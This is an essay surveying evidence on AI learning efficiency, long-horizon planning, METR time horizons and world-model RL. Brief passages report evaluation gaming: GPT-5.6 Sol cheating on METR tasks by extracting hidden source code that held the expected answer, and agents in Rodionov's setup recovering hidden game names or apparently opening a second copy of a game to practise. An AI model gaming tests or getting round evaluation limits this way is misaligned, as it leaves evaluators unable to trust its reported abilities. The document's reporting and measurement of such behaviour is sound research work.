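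Planning also had a separate effect. On a later level of that game, the version without search had a program that correctly predicted all 252 moves so far, but it took 233 actions to finish the level, compared with 65 for the complete system. A system can therefore have an accurate program for the rules it has met and still waste moves because it doesn't look ahead well.

A stronger model may not need so much help. Rodionov (2026) compared four versions of a coding agent in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* One version only had to keep a written description of the game. The other three had to maintain a program that modeled the game, with or without prompts to simplify it and tools to check it against past moves. All four could write and run short programs at any time.

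The version with checking always scored highest, but the choice of model often mattered more. The text-only version rose from 34% with GPT-5.4 at high effort to 73% with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort. For any given model and effort level, the best and worst versions differed by at most 15 points. GPT-5.5 did worse when it had to maintain a program without the simplifying prompts or checks. In a later test, GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort completed every public level with only a written description and took 41% fewer actions than people.

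So an explicit program with checks helps, especially with weaker models, but a strong model can do without it. Both studies used only the public games, and some of the models were released after those games. Rodionov hid the games' names and blocked internet searches to make the games harder for a model to recognise. In earlier versions of his setup, one agent recovered a game's real name, and another appeared to have opened a second copy of a game to practise without using up moves.

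Banwait thinks the main obstacle is perception rather than planning. He gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one game in several forms. When the level was a grid of numbers, the model failed after 200 to 300 actions. With a picture, it solved the level in 12 to 24 actions, and with a picture, a description of the layout and the ability to write code, it took 6. People need about 10. On a harder level, the model failed with pictures alone but succeeded in 6 actions after reading a briefing on what each object did.

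These were single trials. The briefing also included the rules, which a player is supposed to learn, so the trials show that the model could plan once it knew them. In a comparison on the public games, Banwait's automatic briefings raised the score only from 59.4% to 63.5%. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by improving its memory alone, while the model still received each frame as text. Perception clearly matters for some models, but the evidence for memory and for checking predictions is stronger.

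### How much the scores prove

Astra's result is strong evidence that a model can learn from little data after pretraining. Astra had to discover the rules and goals of games that its developers couldn't inspect, and it usually did so in fewer actions than people. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient, because it thought a model might solve a game only after much more exploration.

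Action efficiency doesn't count the data Astra needed before it started to play, so a perfect score on the games doesn't imply a perfect score under Chollet's definition of intelligence.

It matters more whether this type of game was new to the model. A developer could train a model on thousands of invented games of the same type, as developers could with the earlier puzzles. The model would then start with a prior made for this test, and its score would be weak evidence of how it handles situations nobody had prepared it for. The foundation tries to exclude specially prepared systems from its official results, but it can't see what companies train on. There is no public evidence on whether OpenAI trained Astra on such games.

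DiG-bench, released in August 2026, adds a little evidence from a different kind of game. It uses strings of letters and symbols instead of pictures, and each wrong answer can cost one of a few lives. Zeng and colleagues report that Astra won 19 of the 21 public games at maximum effort with a basic harness and all 21 with Schema. At medium effort, it won only 11 with the basic harness. So its ability isn't limited to coloured grids, although practice on many kinds of puzzle game would help with both tests.

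Cost is a weaker objection. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid human testers about $13 per game plus a $5 bonus for each game completed. But most of Astra's cost is for computation, which may get cheaper, and a learner that needs a lot of computation but few observations is still sample-efficient.

The games are also much simpler than most work. A typical human attempt took seven and a half minutes. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, the player sees that result immediately, and the game shows when a level is complete. A new manager may wait months to find out whether a decision was good, and even then can't be sure the decision caused the result. ARC Prize gives similar reasons for saying that it is "not claiming that it is AGI".

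### Whether notes can replace lasting learning

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can use what it learned on one level to solve the next, but not whether it remembers anything a month later. A language model with fixed parameters can remember something that long only if someone stores the information outside it.

Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, calls models' failure to retain what they learn in a session a huge bottleneck. He describes writing an essay with a model whose first suggestions are all bad. He rewrites them, and after about four paragraphs the model begins to make good ones. But what it has learned about his style "is lost by the end of the session".

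In his December 2025 essay, Patel applied the argument to work in general. He described a biologist who has to tell whether a dot on a slide is a certain type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that this would be easy to train for. Patel replied that every laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that people are valuable because nobody has to build a training program for each small part of their job. He expected AI companies to release something they would call continual learning in 2026, but thought matching people might take another 5 to 10 years.

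In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Patel's earlier essay. He said that if four paragraphs are enough to teach a model Patel's style, Patel could save a set of examples and include them every time. Patel had also complained that Claude would undo an improvement to a program because a summary had left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz suggested writing the reason into the code, where the model will see it whenever it makes a change, but he wasn't sure this worked yet.

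These are good answers for knowledge that fits into words or examples. Mowshowitz goes further, saying he could eventually write a program that made a robot play the saxophone, so even a physical skill wouldn't need the kind of practice people do. That may be true, but then an engineer has done much of the learning. Patel complains that someone has to do this work separately for each skill.

*When Memories Get Good*, an essay on LessWrong, describes how a model might do it for itself. After each task, the model would write a few short notes that it always sees and longer documents that it can look up. The essay estimates how long this could last. Suppose a model can hold a million tokens in its input and needs half of that for the task at hand. If it completes ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each, then

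500,000 / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

pass before the notes fill the remaining space. By then, the developer may have released a better model that can shorten the notes or hold more of them.

Space in the context window may soon stop being the main problem. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, a person working eight hours a day, 230 days a year, takes in about five million tokens of language annually. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* reports that the amount of text models can take in has been growing about 30-fold a year, although using the full capacity is slow and expensive.

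The harder problem is writing notes that a later session can use. *When Memories Get Good* concedes that current systems don't do this very well. The model has to predict what information a fresh copy of itself will lack and state it briefly. The essay proposes training for this directly by giving one copy's notes to other copies and rewarding the first according to how well the others do. Its author hadn't tested the idea.

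The two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 provide some evidence on this point. Astra scored at most 62.7% when it could keep only its own notes, and up to 99.9% when it could also keep its reasoning. Its notes evidently left out a lot that it needed, even within a game that takes people a few minutes. However, OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning and summaries, so Astra may have had little practice at relying on notes. If so, the kind of training the essay proposes might help a great deal.

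Developers could instead update the model's parameters as it works. *When Memories Get Good* gives two reasons this is difficult. New training tends to damage what the model already knows (catastrophic forgetting), and even a month's work supplies very little data by the standards of training. The second problem is poor sample efficiency. A model that learned as well from a few examples in training as it does from a few in a prompt could learn a job by doing it.

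Greenblatt thinks people and models differ here only in degree. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, Greenblatt suggests that people learn at work mostly by noticing whether something went well and then adjusting, which is similar to RL. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he thinks they are improving at both. In 2025 he also thought that models failed at most useful tasks for other reasons, such as confusion. Patel gave even odds that a model would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, gave the same odds for the end of 2028.

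The nearest thing to a measurement of lasting learning in 2026 comes from MazeBench, another game, in which players explore a large maze and collect gems over tens of thousands of actions, far more than a model can keep in its input at once. Zeng and colleagues report that Astra, using Schema, collected as many gems as the median of the 50 best human players. Astra kept what it had learned in programs that it could continue to use and correct. Stored knowledge can therefore support learning over a long period without changing the model's parameters.

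A maze has exact rules that a program can record, and each action shows whether the program is right. The biologist's judgment is harder to store because she may not be able to say what makes a dot look wrong. She could show a model a few hundred labelled slides before each session. Neither side has measured whether the model would then judge new slides as well as an assistant who had worked in her laboratory for a month.

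## Whether current models can plan and act over long tasks

An assistant who spends a month in a laboratory has to do more than learn what the slides look like. She labels thousands of them without letting mistakes pile up. She starts a cell culture today because an experiment will need it in three weeks. When the first results look odd, she changes the experiment. People call all of this long-horizon work, but it takes three different abilities:

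- **Execution** is carrying out many steps without an error that ruins the task.
- **Foresight** is finding a plan whose payoff comes late, including steps that look useless or costly at first.
- **Revision** is changing a plan as results come in.

The argument that a general intelligence needs a long planning horizon is about foresight and, where the future is uncertain, the ability to revise plans. Much of the best-known evidence about language models is about execution, which is a separate ability. For example, a payroll program executes millions of steps with no foresight, while a brilliant strategist may be careless about details.

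### How errors build up

Suppose a model has the same chance p of getting each step right, whatever happened before, and a single error ruins the task. Its chance of getting through t steps is p^t. The number of steps it can complete with probability s is therefore

H = ln s / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Steps with a 50% chance of success | Steps with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
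| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

In 2023, LeCun used this kind of arithmetic to argue that models that write one token after another are "doomed". Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw a more hopeful conclusion from it in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Raising accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% makes tasks ten times as long feasible, though it barely changes the score on a test of single steps. Each doubling of length requires the model to halve its error rate, from 1% to 0.5% and then to 0.25%. Scores on short questions can therefore seem to level off while the length of task a model can complete keeps doubling.

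Both conclusions assume that every error is fatal. If a model makes a mistake in 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten of those mistakes, only 0.1% of steps ruin the task, and the length of task it has an even chance of finishing rises from 69 steps to 693. Programmers rely on catching and fixing mistakes this way when they run their code to see what breaks. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to models being more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

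### Following a plan that someone else supplies

To test execution alone, Sinha and colleagues removed any need for knowledge or planning. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best of these, the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Larger models completed more turns before making an error, although the task required no knowledge that the smaller ones lacked.

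Accuracy fell as the task went on, whereas a steady error rate would have left the model as accurate on turn 100 as on turn 1. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. With a fully correct record, very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100. They did worse the more errors the record contained, even though the researchers checked only whether the model had updated the previous total correctly. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning, and larger models were just as prone to it. Pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the way it began, and a text full of mistakes is likely to contain more of them.

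Qwen3 models trained with RL to reason before they answer held steady in accuracy at turn 100, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This may be because RL rewards success rather than a likely continuation, or because these models worked out each turn without seeing their reasoning from earlier turns. Asking models without this training to check their own answers only partly reduced the effect of earlier errors on their accuracy.

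Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. The last column applies the formula above to their results.

| Model | Steps in one reply | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

Without written reasoning, even very large models failed at more than about six steps. By 2025, reasoning had made the best model very reliable at carrying out a long series of given steps. Addition is an easy case, because a model can add the numbers in any order and never has to choose between actions. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. The results show that a model can fail a long task even with a perfect plan, so failure alone isn't evidence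 of bad planning.

### METR's measurements

METR's time horizon combines execution with some foresight and revision, in proportions that vary from task to task. METR runs a model six times on each task and checks the runs for cheating. The curve it fits to the results is logistic, and we can write it as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time the task takes a skilled person, h is the 50% time horizon, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In 2025, METR gave GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on LessWrong. Those figures make k about 0.8. The curve then gives GPT-5 a 36% chance on a task twice as long as its 50% horizon and 24% on one four times as long.

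If errors accumulated at a constant rate, the 50% horizon would be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon. For GPT-5, it was 5.5 times the 80% horizon. This suggests that length is only part of what makes a task hard for a model, and fits the variation METR found among tasks of similar length.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, tracks the 50% horizon across successive models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives the 50% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview.

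| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours, on a later and larger set of tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | At least 16 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every five months. But Lee quotes a METR researcher, David Rein, who calls the measurement "extremely noisy." METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. At that rate of doubling, the horizon would take nearly a year and a half to grow from the low end to the high end.

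The measurements are noisy because too few tasks are hard enough. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks, and The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. When METR (2026) enlarged the set in January, it had timed people on only five of its 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. The figure for Mythos Preview therefore shows that the model can do most of METR's tasks, but it doesn't establish how much longer a task the model could handle.

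In June, cheating made the measure harder still to interpret. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
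| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable for judging whether a customer would get usable work, but it may underestimate ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes most of the evidence about long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide.

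In November, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

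### Long tasks that need little foresight

A time horizon of 16 hours refers to how long the tasks take a person, and a model may complete them without planning 16 hours ahead. For example, moving 200 functions in an old program to a new library may take a programmer two days, but each function is a separate small problem, and a test shows within seconds whether the new version works. A model can finish the job by planning only one function at a time. Choosing how to organise a company's customer records may take ten minutes but requires planning much further ahead, because a bad choice can cause trouble for years.

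METR's longest tasks are less mechanical than this example, and those that resemble debugging a complicated system require a model to revise its approach. But the tasks are self-contained and well specified, and failed tests often reveal a model's mistakes long before the end of the task.

METR says that agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when automatic checks are used. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that time horizons in areas such as self-driving and computer use follow similar trends but differ in length. METR expects time horizons for all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

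### Planning inside a model and in puzzles

The clearest evidence that a language model can plan ahead comes from the very small task of writing a rhyming couplet. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku considers possible final words before it begins the second line, rather than looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the end. After a first line ending in "grab it", activity inside the model represented candidates including "rabbit" and "habit".

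The researchers then suppressed the activity for "rabbit", and the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led sensibly to "green". The chosen ending therefore shaped the words before it, as a plan would. Nobody had trained the model specifically to plan its rhymes. This is evidence that the model plans ahead, but only over about half a dozen words, and its training data included a great many poems.

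Classical planning problems require more steps. In Blocksworld, the solver has to rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern, lifting one block at a time. This tests foresight because the solver sometimes has to take apart a stack that already looks right. Researchers can disguise the problem by replacing words such as "stack" and "block" with unrelated ones, which keeps the logic the same but means a model can't rely on recalling solutions it has read.

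Sinha and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which language models struggled to match conventional planning programs. That year, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 98% of ordinary Blocksworld problems but only 53% of disguised versions. In 2025, Augusto Corrêa and colleagues found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard problems as LAMA, a well-established planning program. Disguising the problems still lowered GPT-5's score, though by less than earlier studies had reported for older models.

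A model that only repeated remembered plans should fail almost completely once the words change. GPT-5 didn't, so it must do some planning of its own. The drop in its performance suggests that familiarity helps too, though people would also find a puzzle harder if all its verbs were nonsense. These problems state every rule in advance and nothing unexpected happens, so they don't test whether a model can revise a plan.

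### Running a business and improving a program

Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs introduced in 2025, comes closer to ordinary work. A model runs a vending machine for months of simulated time. It orders stock from suppliers, waits for deliveries, sets prices and pays a daily fee. The model has to pay for stock before it can sell it, so it needs some foresight as well as the ability to carry out and revise a plan.

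In the original study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned its $500 into about $2,200 on average, while the single human tester ended with about $840. But every model had some runs that collapsed. In one, Claude wrongly assumed that an order had arrived, decided to close the business, and then tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI. These collapses were not clearly related to how full the model's context window was. They look more like self-conditioning, in which one misreading leads to another, than a failure to understand that the business needs stock before it can sell anything.

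Later models did better. On a revised version from November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro ended a simulated year with about $5,500 on average, again starting from $500. But a simulated year gives faster feedback than a real one, because a model can get next month's sales results within minutes. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes trials in a real café and a real shop, where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. It reports that models still struggle with complex, real-world tasks.

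The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, provides a test of revision. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains how METR used the competition to find the budget at which people become better value than an AI agent. METR calls this budget the expenditure horizon.

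METR estimated that a further 1% gain in speed takes a person about 16 hours and costs roughly $2,500. It then gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up an already highly optimised version. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, so even the best agents were better value than a person only on small budgets.

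The human cost is very uncertain, and most of the human hours went into ideas that failed. The pattern is still informative, because the agents fell behind as the budget grew even though a training run shows within minutes whether an idea worked. They seem to have been better at finding easy improvements than at using a long series of failures to find a better approach. These agents used models from before the summer of 2026. METR (2026) used a limited-budget version of the competition again in September to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5.

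### Real research tasks

AI companies can also study how models handle work delegated by their own staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported how often coding agents completed its researchers' tasks. OpenAI said it now had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. But that month the technology writer Ramez Naam read the figures for January to July as showing that performance on real research tasks was flat.

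OpenAI published newer figures in November in a second post, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). They show clear improvement:

| Time the task would take a person | Completed without help, March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Even so, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also published in November, Ramez Naam argues that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what models can do at work. By his calculation, agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. METR-style estimates for the best models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks at four hours.

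Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. This seems to conflict with the table, but both can be right. We can put METR's kind of curve through OpenAI's two figures for each month, treating the groups as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

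On this rough estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The estimate relies on a curve fitted to only two points, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. But the pattern is consistent with agents getting much better at difficult tasks while still failing a fair number of easy ones, perhaps because a request was vague or needed information the agent couldn't have. Such failures would seriously limit how far people can leave agents unsupervised, but they wouldn't show that agents are unable to plan ahead.

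Part of Naam's gap arises because METR sets the length of a task by timing skilled people who are new to the project. By the estimate Naam cites, an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times as fast, which would reduce his ratios to between three and four. According to iXBT's Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved. The success rates understate progress if staff now delegate harder work, and overstate it if they have learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly.

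Naam argues persuasively that a model's time horizon on a benchmark can't be used as a measure of its performance at work. His figures are weaker evidence about planning, because they combine all three abilities and also depend on how well people explain what they want.

### Whether planning extends to longer tasks

One explanation of these results is that next-token prediction and RL on short tasks produce a general ability to plan, which extends to longer tasks. The rhyming experiment shows that prediction alone can produce a plan, because the best way to predict the next word of a poem is to anticipate how the line will end. A model that can plan one line might plan a paragraph and then a program. RL adds practice at noticing mistakes and trying another approach. This explanation fits the growth of METR's time horizon from minutes to hours and GPT-5's success on disguised planning problems.

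The rival explanation is that models mostly reuse plans from their training data, and fail where feedback is slow. Software projects resemble one another, and advice on organising them is available online. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Reed's argument that most skills need practice also supports this explanation, because nobody can give a model thousands of attempts at a ten-year project. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents still struggle with research judgment and experiment planning.

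The disguised problems and the real improvements on an already optimised speedrun make it hard to maintain that models only reuse plans. The claim about slow feedback has more support, but most of the evidence for it mixes slow feedback with other difficulties. Scoring a philosophical argument requires no waiting, yet models still do worse than people, apparently because nobody can check the answer automatically, so developers can't easily train for it. Agents in the speedrun also fell behind on larger budgets, even though feedback was fast and automatic.

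OpenAI's results by type of work suggest that neither the length of a task nor the speed of its feedback is enough to predict whether a model will succeed. According to iXBT's report, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Monitoring can take many hours, but it mostly requires attention and a few known responses. A program can test code for serving models and give quick feedback, yet writing that code was among the agents' weakest areas.

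There is strong evidence that models can carry out long tasks, at least when the instructions are clear. They can also revise their work when a test shows an error, though they learn less from a long run of failures than experts do. They can plan ahead over short horizons and in problems with known rules. None of these tests shows whether a model can correctly judge that a year of losses is worth accepting for a gain nobody has described in advance. Testing this would take at least a year for each decision, and one success could be luck. People have the same difficulty judging each other, which is why investors look at what a founder has done before.

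## Whether closing the gap takes a new learning method

People don't need thousands of practice attempts to make some decisions that take a year to play out, partly because they can imagine what would follow from each choice. Model-based RL gives a machine a similar ability, and some researchers think it is the main thing language models lack. They disagree about whether anyone has found the right version and how much computation it would need.

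### What is missing and what it would cost

Byrnes, who trained as a physicist and now studies the brain's algorithms, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that the brain uses a kind of model-based RL that AI researchers haven't discovered. He guesses that whoever finds it could train a system with human-level intelligence from scratch on about one consumer graphics card.

Knoche thinks researchers already know roughly what the missing parts are: world models, replay of past experience, synthetic data, better reward signals and continual learning. Someone still has to make them work together outside narrow settings, and he expects this to take more computation than today's leading systems use.

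Bouchard agrees with Byrnes that something basic is missing, but concludes that general intelligence is far away. In late 2025, Bouchard put the chance of reaching it by the end of 2032 at well under one in a thousand.

| | What is missing | Computation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | An undiscovered kind of model-based RL | About one consumer graphics card |
| Knoche | Known parts that nobody has combined at scale | More than leading systems use now |
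| Bouchard | An unknown way to learn quickly and generalize | No estimate, but scaling current methods won't be enough |

Byrnes and Bouchard can both be right about what is missing, because someone could find the missing method next year or in fifty years. Bouchard admits that it might come soon and argues only that we have no particular reason to expect it. Given that, an estimate of one in a thousand looks too confident. RL on problems with checkable answers became a central part of training for every leading model in about a year, so a new method could spread quickly once someone found it.

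Byrnes infers that there is a fairly simple method for learning almost anything. His main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he thinks is more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random connections. The cortex's design has to fit into a small genome and had little time to evolve after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet people invented farming, science and rockets. Someone who opens a restaurant learns the business by running it, whereas Byrnes expects AI developers to collect thousands of restaurant owners' emails or build a simulated restaurant first.

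One reader objected that several newer network designs match the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that most remaining gains will come from scale. Another replied that the designs may share a limitation because researchers train them all in much the same way. Both explanations fit the evidence. Byrnes also rejects the argument that someone would already have found a much better method if one existed, pointing out that people took a long time to put wheels on suitcases. That example shows that people can overlook a good idea for a long time, but it doesn't show that a much better learning method exists.

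The brain's rule for adjusting its connections is another candidate for the missing method. It almost certainly differs from backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how to change each parameter of an artificial network. But Knoche points out that the proposed biologically plausible alternatives don't do better than backpropagation on computer chips. They suit a brain, where signals are slow, noisy and mostly local, and chips have none of these problems.

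Byrnes's estimate of one graphics card doesn't depend mainly on how little data people need. He bases it on how much computation he thinks the brain does. A reader of his essay put the computation in a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10²³ calculations, which would have cost about $200,000 in 2025. A card that does 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second would need

3 × 10²³ / 10¹⁴ = 3 × 10⁹ seconds

or about 95 years. To finish in a year, it would need a method that takes about a hundredth as much computation. Byrnes thinks that much of the activity in a brain cell does no useful computing. Engineers may need 22 parameters to describe the physics of a transistor, for example, although a computer uses it only as a switch. Knoche doubts that the saving is large enough, and thinks training would take at least a thousand times what the best consumer card can provide.

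This disagreement matters for governments because they can monitor a few large data centres but would have little hope of controlling training that anyone could do on a gaming computer.

### Practising in an imagined world

Model-based RL saves real experience by letting an agent practise in its world model. A typical system repeats these steps:

1. The agent acts for a while and records what it saw, what it did and what reward it received.
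2. A network learns to compress each observation into a short list of numbers and to predict the next list, and the reward, from the agent's action.
3. Starting from a recorded situation, the agent chooses an action, predicts the result, chooses another action and so on. This produces an imagined rollout.
4. The agent scores the rollout by adding up the predicted rewards. A second network, called a critic, estimates how much reward would follow after the rollout ends.
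5. The agent uses the scores to improve its choices, then returns to the real world for more data.

For an imagined rollout of three steps, the score is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³V

where V is the critic's estimate. If the rewards are 0, 0 and 1, γ is 0.9 and V is 10, the score is 0.81 + 7.29 = 8.1. Most of it comes from events the agent never simulated.

The critic is important because errors build up in long rollouts, as they do in long tasks. An agent can therefore do better by simulating only a short way ahead and using the critic to estimate the reward after that.

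Dreamer, a series of systems by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, uses imagined rollouts to train the agent's policy. DreamerV3 (2023) matched or beat specialised methods on more than 150 tasks, using the same settings for all of them. It was also the first to collect diamonds in the game *Minecraft* from scratch without human examples, a task that takes thousands of decisions with few rewards along the way.

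Dreamer 4 (2025) found diamonds without playing the game during training. It learned a world model from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, then practised inside that model. It did much better than earlier systems trained on 100 times as much data, though it found diamonds in only a small share of its games. When it was given all the video but only 100 hours of key and mouse records, it still learned most of what it could have learned about the effects of actions from the full records. A future system might therefore learn how the world works from ordinary video and need much less data on how to act in it.

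Still, 2,500 hours is almost a year of playing eight hours a day, far more than a new human player needs. Dreamer 4 shows that a world model can learn from much less data than other machines, but not that current world models learn as efficiently as people.

EfficientZero V2 (2024) also uses its world model to search before each move. It samples some possible actions and spends most of its simulations on the promising ones. With 16 candidate actions and a budget of 64 simulations, it can run one simulation on each action, then two on each of the best eight, four on each of the best four, and eight on each of the best two. The system also goes back over old experience with its latest model and policy, so it can learn more from it.

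Language models have no equivalent stage in their training. They probably learn an implicit world model in pretraining, but developers can't easily use it to generate reliable rollouts for practice. RL on code doesn't need a world model, because running a program takes less compute than predicting what it would do, and is more accurate. Developers do simulate users for a model to talk to, which is a narrow form of the same idea. A general world model would help most with work where real attempts are slow and the results are hard to check.

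### Why rare rewards are so hard

Researchers tested EfficientZero V2 on 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play on each. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the human baseline scores 1, its average was 2.43 and its median was 1.29. It beat the human baseline on 15 games, but its results varied widely.

| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| *Demon Attack* | 23,000 | 2,000 |
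| *Asterix* | 62,000 | 8,500 |
| *Crazy Climber* | 112,000 | 36,000 |
| *Alien* | 1,500 | 7,100 |
| *Seaquest* | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| *Private Eye* | 100 | 70,000 |

The average is high partly because a few very large wins outweigh the failures. The system did best on games that mostly reward quick reactions and give points often. It did badly on games where points are rare or come long after the actions that earned them, and on games where the player has to explore a large maze. The human baseline beat every deep RL system in the comparison, including this one, on nine of the 26 games.

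*Private Eye* shows why sample efficiency and long-horizon planning depend on each other. An agent that has never reached a distant reward has no example to learn from. Its world model predicts no reward in any direction, so even a perfect search can't find the way to one. More imagined practice won't help, because the imagined rollouts lack the reward too. To plan far ahead, the agent needs data about distant rewards, and to collect that data in two hours it has to explore in a sensible direction, as a person can by guessing that a key opens a door before opening one.

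One of several ways around this problem is to reward an agent for curiosity, for example when it reaches a situation that is new to it or that its model predicts badly. Agent57, a DeepMind system from 2020, used rewards for novelty to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a larger Atari set. But it used tens of billions of frames per game, over 100,000 times as many as EfficientZero V2 was allowed.

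Curiosity might help more when a learner has many things to try. Digital Trends' *Scientists made robots curious like toddlers, and it helped them learn language* describes simulated robots that learned to follow commands such as "push left magenta dumbbell". Robots that were also rewarded for curiosity learned to understand the language in about half the time. A twofold improvement is useful but tiny compared with most estimates of the gap. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone has suggested that built-in rewards may explain much of why people learn so efficiently, but Byrnes doubts that rewards explain much of the gap.

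Later systems have done well at long tasks by getting the missing knowledge from existing data. Dreamer 4 learned from recordings in which people had already found diamonds, so it didn't have to discover where they are. In ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra explored unfamiliar games efficiently after pretraining on an enormous amount of text. These results suggest that world models work much better with a good prior, but they don't yet show that an agent can learn a game like *Private Eye* from scratch in two hours.

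Another possible improvement is to let the world model skip details. Someone planning a holiday thinks about flying to Rome and finding a hotel, without predicting every step through the airport. If a task takes 10,000 key presses and the agent predicts the result of each with 99% accuracy, it has almost no chance of predicting the whole sequence correctly. If it can divide the task into 20 stages and predict each with the same accuracy, its chance rises to 82%.

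One of Knoche's readers considers this ability crucial to how people plan with little data, and says few systems use it to train an agent. Language describes events at every level of detail, from "press the button" to "start a company", so a language model may already have much of the knowledge it needs, even if nobody has worked out how to use that knowledge for reliable imagined practice.

### Getting more from the same data

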